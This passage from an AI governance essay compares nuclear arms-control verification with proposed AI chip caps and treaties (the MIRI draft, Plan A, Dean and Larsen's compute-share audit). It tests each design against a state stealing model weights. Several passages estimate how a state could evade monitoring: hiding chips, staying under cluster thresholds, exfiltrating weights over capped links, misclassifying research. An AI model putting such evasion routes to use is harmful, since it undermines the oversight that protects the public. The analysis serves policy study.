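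Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had daily access to Iran's main enrichment plant, used electronic seals, and monitored centrifuge production. If Iran refused access to an undeclared site, the deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve the dispute. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on low-enriched uranium in July 2019 and began enriching to 60% in April 2021. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran could rebuild its enrichment capacity because its engineers had kept their knowledge and the deal had put most of the surplus centrifuges in storage without destroying them. A state that stored its surplus chips could return to its old capacity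 even faster.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

The amount of material a bomb needs has changed little since 1945. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough. Later designs got far more explosive force from the same amount, but a ceiling on plutonium would still limit the number of bombs in much the same way. By contrast, Nvidia's leading chip went from 312 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to about 2,500 trillion in 2025, and better training methods add to that gain. Centrifuges, like chips, can be replaced with more productive models. If Iran had replaced its 5,060 machines with ones five times as productive, the 13 months would have shrunk to about 11 weeks, which is why the deal also restricted newer models.

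Plutonium's main isotope also has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a mistake in the first count remains dangerous for generations. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that its plutonium stock was 2.8 tons smaller than its records implied. The gap was 2.5% of the 111 tons the country had made or acquired, but enough for 700 bombs at 4 kilograms each. Chips wear out within years, so errors in the first count would matter for less time under a chip cap.

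Chips and centrifuges both have civilian uses. Wood and colleagues calculate that a centrifuge plant fueling one power reactor could begin switching to weapons production within days and could make enough uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Such a plant is also easier to hide than a large data center. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, similar to a food-service business, while a 2,000-square-meter hall filled with 10,000 H100s and their cooling equipment would use about 5,000 watts per square meter.

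But most countries can do without centrifuges because they can buy reactor fuel abroad, while they need AI chips, or access to them, for ordinary services. The nuclear precedents therefore give weaker support for a stock cap. The Soviet Union had no plutonium when it received the bomb's design, but B would probably have many legal chips when it stole M, so a cap could not impose the years of delay that the Soviet Union and Pakistan faced.

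A nuclear test confirms that a design works, and the National Research Council thinks states could develop crude fission weapons without one. But a developer cannot make a model without training it, so an enforced limit on training runs would restrict honest developers more than a test ban restricts bomb designers.

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, adds that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies do most AI development. He compares AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments restricted in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Annual sales of those chemicals were about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion. The two figures are not directly comparable, but Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is 30 times larger.

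He also argues that superintelligent AI could destroy the state that built it, which gives states a reason for restraint that nuclear weapons do not. That reason would be weaker for B if A had already used M for months without a disaster.

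## Agreements that use both limits

The 2015 Iran deal limited centrifuges, enriched uranium and enrichment levels together because Iran could have used a gap in one limit to get around the others. Three AI proposals also combine several rules. The MIRI draft of November 2025 and Plan A, the main plan in *AI 2040*, describe agreements led by the United States and China. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a rule for AI companies. None of the three relies mainly on a cap on the chips a state may hold, but all of them require someone to account for chips.

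### Monitored chips and restricted research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. These two countries would form its first Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections. The United States and China would also keep gathering intelligence on each other, since each would want to verify the other's compliance itself.

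The coalition would first search for existing chips. Owners would have to move any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, into a monitored site. Inspectors would have constant physical access to these chips and would start by checking whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which would reduce the need for inspections.

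The limits on training runs and post-training described earlier would apply at these sites. The draft also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable or undermine the inspections. MIRI's researchers dislike this ban but consider it necessary. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control, so after three years the 16-chip threshold would fall below a single H100. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump, as the Transformer did when it cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. MIRI's researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough for governments to keep track of them through interviews and whistleblower programs.

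Suppose B steals M under this treaty. M's training run was a hundred times the draft's limit, so A must have trained M before the treaty or under an exemption. As under any limit on training runs, the copying would go unrecorded. If B ran M at a monitored site, it would look like permitted use unless inspectors checked which model was running.

B could also avoid the monitored sites. M fits on 13 H100s, so a cluster just under the threshold can run one copy, or 20 to 160 agents by the earlier estimates. The threshold applies to each group of chips, so B could set up a hundred such clusters in separate buildings and run at least 2,000 agents. The coalition might notice B collecting the 1,600 chips it would need, since the coalition would track all new chips.

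The MIRI draft restricts B much more when B tries to improve M. B could not lawfully do heavy post-training, train a successor or research better methods. The research ban matters most, but to enforce it against M's agents, inspectors would have to read the agents' work. If the ban failed, B could train a more capable model each year within the same training limits. If the search for chips failed, B could ignore those limits on hidden hardware. MIRI's researchers therefore think the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock, and reject the argument that old chips stop mattering once new ones greatly outnumber them.

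A state with a large legal stock of chips could leave the treaty and begin a banned run at once. MIRI's researchers accept that dismantling the chip industry would give the world more warning, perhaps a decade or more. They would keep the chips so that people can still use today's AI, and they expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty to be enough. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a state's AI development. But with a million chips, B could train a model of M's size in three days, and if it had already stolen M, it would not need to train one. Sanctions would come too late, so the researchers' plan depends on governments being ready to act within days.

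Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. The draft's designers acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligent AI.

### Public methods and guarded weights

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* takes nearly the opposite approach to research. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which they delay until 2040. They move almost all chips into jointly audited data centers. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the plan as an arms control deal centered on openness. Roughly, anyone could see what an AI researcher can see and run the same experiments.

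Plan A therefore assumes that methods will leak. Its rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if only auditors' edited reports, model weights and researchers could leave the research sites, and 14% even if the researchers had to stay inside. Its main defense is to slow the discovery of new methods and get most of the improvement in AI from larger training runs.

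They want to protect weights from the most capable states rather than assume the weights will leak, because stolen weights would greatly accelerate secret projects and make misuse more likely. They don't consider either result necessarily fatal, but they think secure weights will probably be essential once models match top human experts. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, explains that in the scenario the two countries quickly become confident in their protections and resume training larger models in January 2030. If they were not confident, they could stay paused. But the plan partly depends on the two countries eventually agreeing on whether anyone can steal weights.

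To protect the weights, Plan A separates research sites from sites that only run approved models. It would limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second and copy all of that data to a public database. Astral Codex Ten adds that guards would search people for portable drives and that stealing weights over the network would take decades. That estimate seems too optimistic for a model like M. A thief who controlled the whole connection could send M's terabyte in under 12 days, and one who secretly used 1% of it would need a little over three years. The weights also have to be sent from the research sites to the sites that run them over a much faster channel, which gives thieves another target.

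If B steals M, it can't run its copy at a declared site, because those sites run only approved models and A's auditors are inside. B may not need to, since the plan would give everyone access to the approved models. The theft mainly lets B use M for things the monitors would refuse or record, which requires hidden chips. If B owns a million chips and hides 1.5% of them, the share that the plan's designers expect governments to miss, it has 15,000 hidden chips and can run about 150,000 agents at ten per chip. It can also read all the latest methods for improving M without spying on anyone. The designers estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but that estimate would probably be too long in this case.

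### The threat to destroy chips

Plan A also relies on a threat that its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put its data centers in Canada under the same conditions. If either country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending its messages and destroy the data centers within its reach.

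Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, argues that Plan A would make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. While the two countries hold back better software, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as in 2030. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could take less than a day.

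Davidson doubts that the threat would prevent this. A state might need days to detect a violation and destroy the violator's data centers, and by then the explosion could be over. He worries more that the injured state would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage country A from enforcing the agreement, since country B would destroy its data centers in return. The two countries would also have to eliminate each other's chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, so enforcement could destroy most of their physical economies.

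B's copying of one file would hardly justify that loss for A, and B could hide copies before an attack. But the attack would leave B with few chips to run them on, as a very low chip cap would, only later. According to Forethought, each country would store some chips out of the other's reach, in proportion to its stock before the agreement. After mutual destruction, the United States would have about ten times as much computing power as China, up from less than twice as much before.

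Davidson also objects that Plan A would help China nearly catch up in chips and fully catch up in methods, which would leave China much stronger if the agreement failed. The prospect of catching up also gives China a reason to sign, because it would avoid the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject.

Plan A's designers rely mainly on the threat of destruction to counter the danger of a growing chip stock, and Davidson doubts that threat. But Larsen, one of the designers, concedes that a version of Plan A could meet the objection by limiting computing power instead of methods, and that this version would be easier to enforce.

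*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of the debate, begins its list of criticisms with the claims that America or China would never agree. One critic cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers. The survey replies that anyone who thinks the plan is impossible should work on an alternative, but that would not persuade the Canadian voters. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the designers respond to the criticism that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. They say the opposite is true. Their scenario does let the two countries pause or change the pace as they learn more, but data centers already built in Mongolia would be hard to move.

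### Plan S and Plan A*

*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, an indefinite halt to all progress in frontier AI. Larsen says the halt would last at least a few years, and that versions of the plan differ on what would end it, such as enough progress on alignment or reliable lie detectors. Inspectors would check declarations and visit sites, but they would not need to see anyone's algorithms, since nobody would be developing new ones at scale.

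In the Plan S scenario, chip factories expand slowly under tight regulation. The designers treat the commenters' proposal to dismantle the chip industry, described earlier, as a variant of the plan. Whether the factories stay open matters a great deal after a theft. If they do, B may be able to run more copies of M each year. If they close and a fifth of B's original million chips wear out annually, B has 400,000 after three years and can run 4 million agents instead of 10 million.

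According to the survey, the designers sympathize with Plan S but don't recommend it, because they expect it to be unstable and hard to win support for. If it collapsed, B would still have M. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S and doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

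A contributor to *AI 2040* proposes another variant, Plan A*, which would severely restrict the supply of chips and, as a result, slow progress in methods. The contributor thinks this could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the scenario's designers ranks it among about five competitors to the main plan. Davidson leans toward something similar, a ban on new computing capacity and chip factories followed by slow improvement in software. He argues that governments could easily add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centers.

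Plan A* comes closest of these plans to a chip-stock cap, but it restricts the world's supply and need not set a ceiling for each state. Larsen also lists "GPU Arms Control", under which countries would limit their stock or flow of AI chips, as a plan that deserves a detailed scenario. He gives it one sentence, so it is a research suggestion rather than a treaty design.

Larsen also estimates that if such a limit left research with a tenth of the chips, an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same relation held for larger cuts, reducing B's stock from 1 million chips to 10,000 would make the explosion take about 36 times as long, with a range of roughly 12 to 64.

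The weakness of Plan A* is that companies would put their effort into methods, which leak more easily than chips. Davidson proposes reducing the damage by improving security and favoring methods that work only at large scale. Legitimate projects could also tailor their software so closely to their own chips that it would run very inefficiently on anyone else's. That would slow a stolen M too, at least until B's engineers adapted it. If these measures failed, B's capped chips would become more productive with each leak, as they would under a simple stock cap.

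### A limit on the share used for research

Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's chip stock used to make AI more capable, but not the size of the stock. The company would log every hour of chip time, with the type of work, the user, the model and the data. It would convert the hours into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would classify each job. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

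In their example, a company without a limit uses 66% of its computing for capabilities (64% for research and development and 2% for customer use that later feeds into training). With the limit, the capabilities share falls to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. By Larsen's estimate of how computing affects speed, a cut of this size would make an intelligence explosion about 2.5 times slower.

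If A's developer follows this rule and B steals M, the log shows nothing unusual, because copying a file takes almost no chip time. The log would be more useful against distillation, because each entry for outside use records the account and the number of tokens. An auditor could notice one customer collecting a trillion tokens of M's answers, unless the customer spread them over many accounts.

The rule would bind B's government only if a treaty extended it to B. Even then, B could use 800,000 of a million chips to run M, since running a model for ordinary purposes does not count as capabilities research. B could use the other 200,000 to train a new model of M's size in about two weeks, instead of three days with the full million. If B had only 10,000 chips in total, the same training would take four years under the rule instead of 289 days. The rule would thus slow B's research about fivefold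 but hardly limit its use of M.

Dean and Larsen think that a company under strong pressure could cheat a basic version of this audit, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a developer that reported 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more than the limit. B, which has a million chips, could hide 60,000 of them within that error, enough to train a model of M's size in 48 days. An audit that works well to slow a company's overall research could therefore miss a whole training run by a state.

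Dean and Larsen also worry that companies could do research on outside computers or label capabilities research as something else. Capabilities research has no sharp boundary with other research, and executives could lie about the figures. They would require each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. They would also make false statements legally risky, which should lead directors to check the figures themselves. That is a reasonable answer for a company with shareholders and regulators, but a government running a secret program has neither. If the classification failed, nothing else in the design would limit B.

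A fixed share also allows research to grow with the number of chips. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces research computing by a factor of 3.3, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by about that factor each year. A company that grew at the same rate would regain its original research computing after one year. To prevent that, the parties would have to keep lowering the share or limit the chips as well.

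### What leaders have called for and agreed

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and none of the three steps he lists is a ceiling on national chip stocks.

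The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk but have announced much less than any of these designs would require. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

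None of these reported commitments limits training runs or chips. They are closer to the transparency and confidence-building measures in the first stage of the MIRI draft. Its designers propose starting there because they see no political will yet for the full agreement.

### Five designs and four events

The table compares what would happen under each design if B stole weights, stole research secrets, smuggled chips or withdrew. It assumes that B is a member and that a treaty has extended Dean and Larsen's rule to states. The entries are inferences from the designs, not their designers' own claims.

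| Design | B steals M's weights | B steals research secrets | B smuggles in chips | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run limit alone | B can run M on all its chips but cannot lawfully train a large successor | B can train better models below the threshold | B breaks the rule only if it uses the chips for a forbidden run | B can start a large run at once on whatever chips it has |
| Chip-stock cap alone | The ceiling limits how many copies B can run and how fast it can improve M | B gets more from the same chips | B gains capacity and breaks the rule if its total exceeds the ceiling | B starts with the capped stock and has to make or buy more |
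| MIRI draft | Inspectors may not recognize M, but the bans on training and research restrict improvements | B breaks the research ban if it develops the secrets further | B breaks the rule if it gathers more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site | B keeps M and its chips, and faces sanctions or force |
| Plan A | B cannot run its copy at declared sites but can run it on hidden chips | B gains little, because most methods are already public | B can combine hidden chips with public methods | B loses most of its chips if the other side carries out its threat |
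| Dean and Larsen | B can run M on most of its chips, but only a fixed share can go to research | B gets more from the same research share | B can do research on chips that never enter the log | B can move all its chips to research at once |
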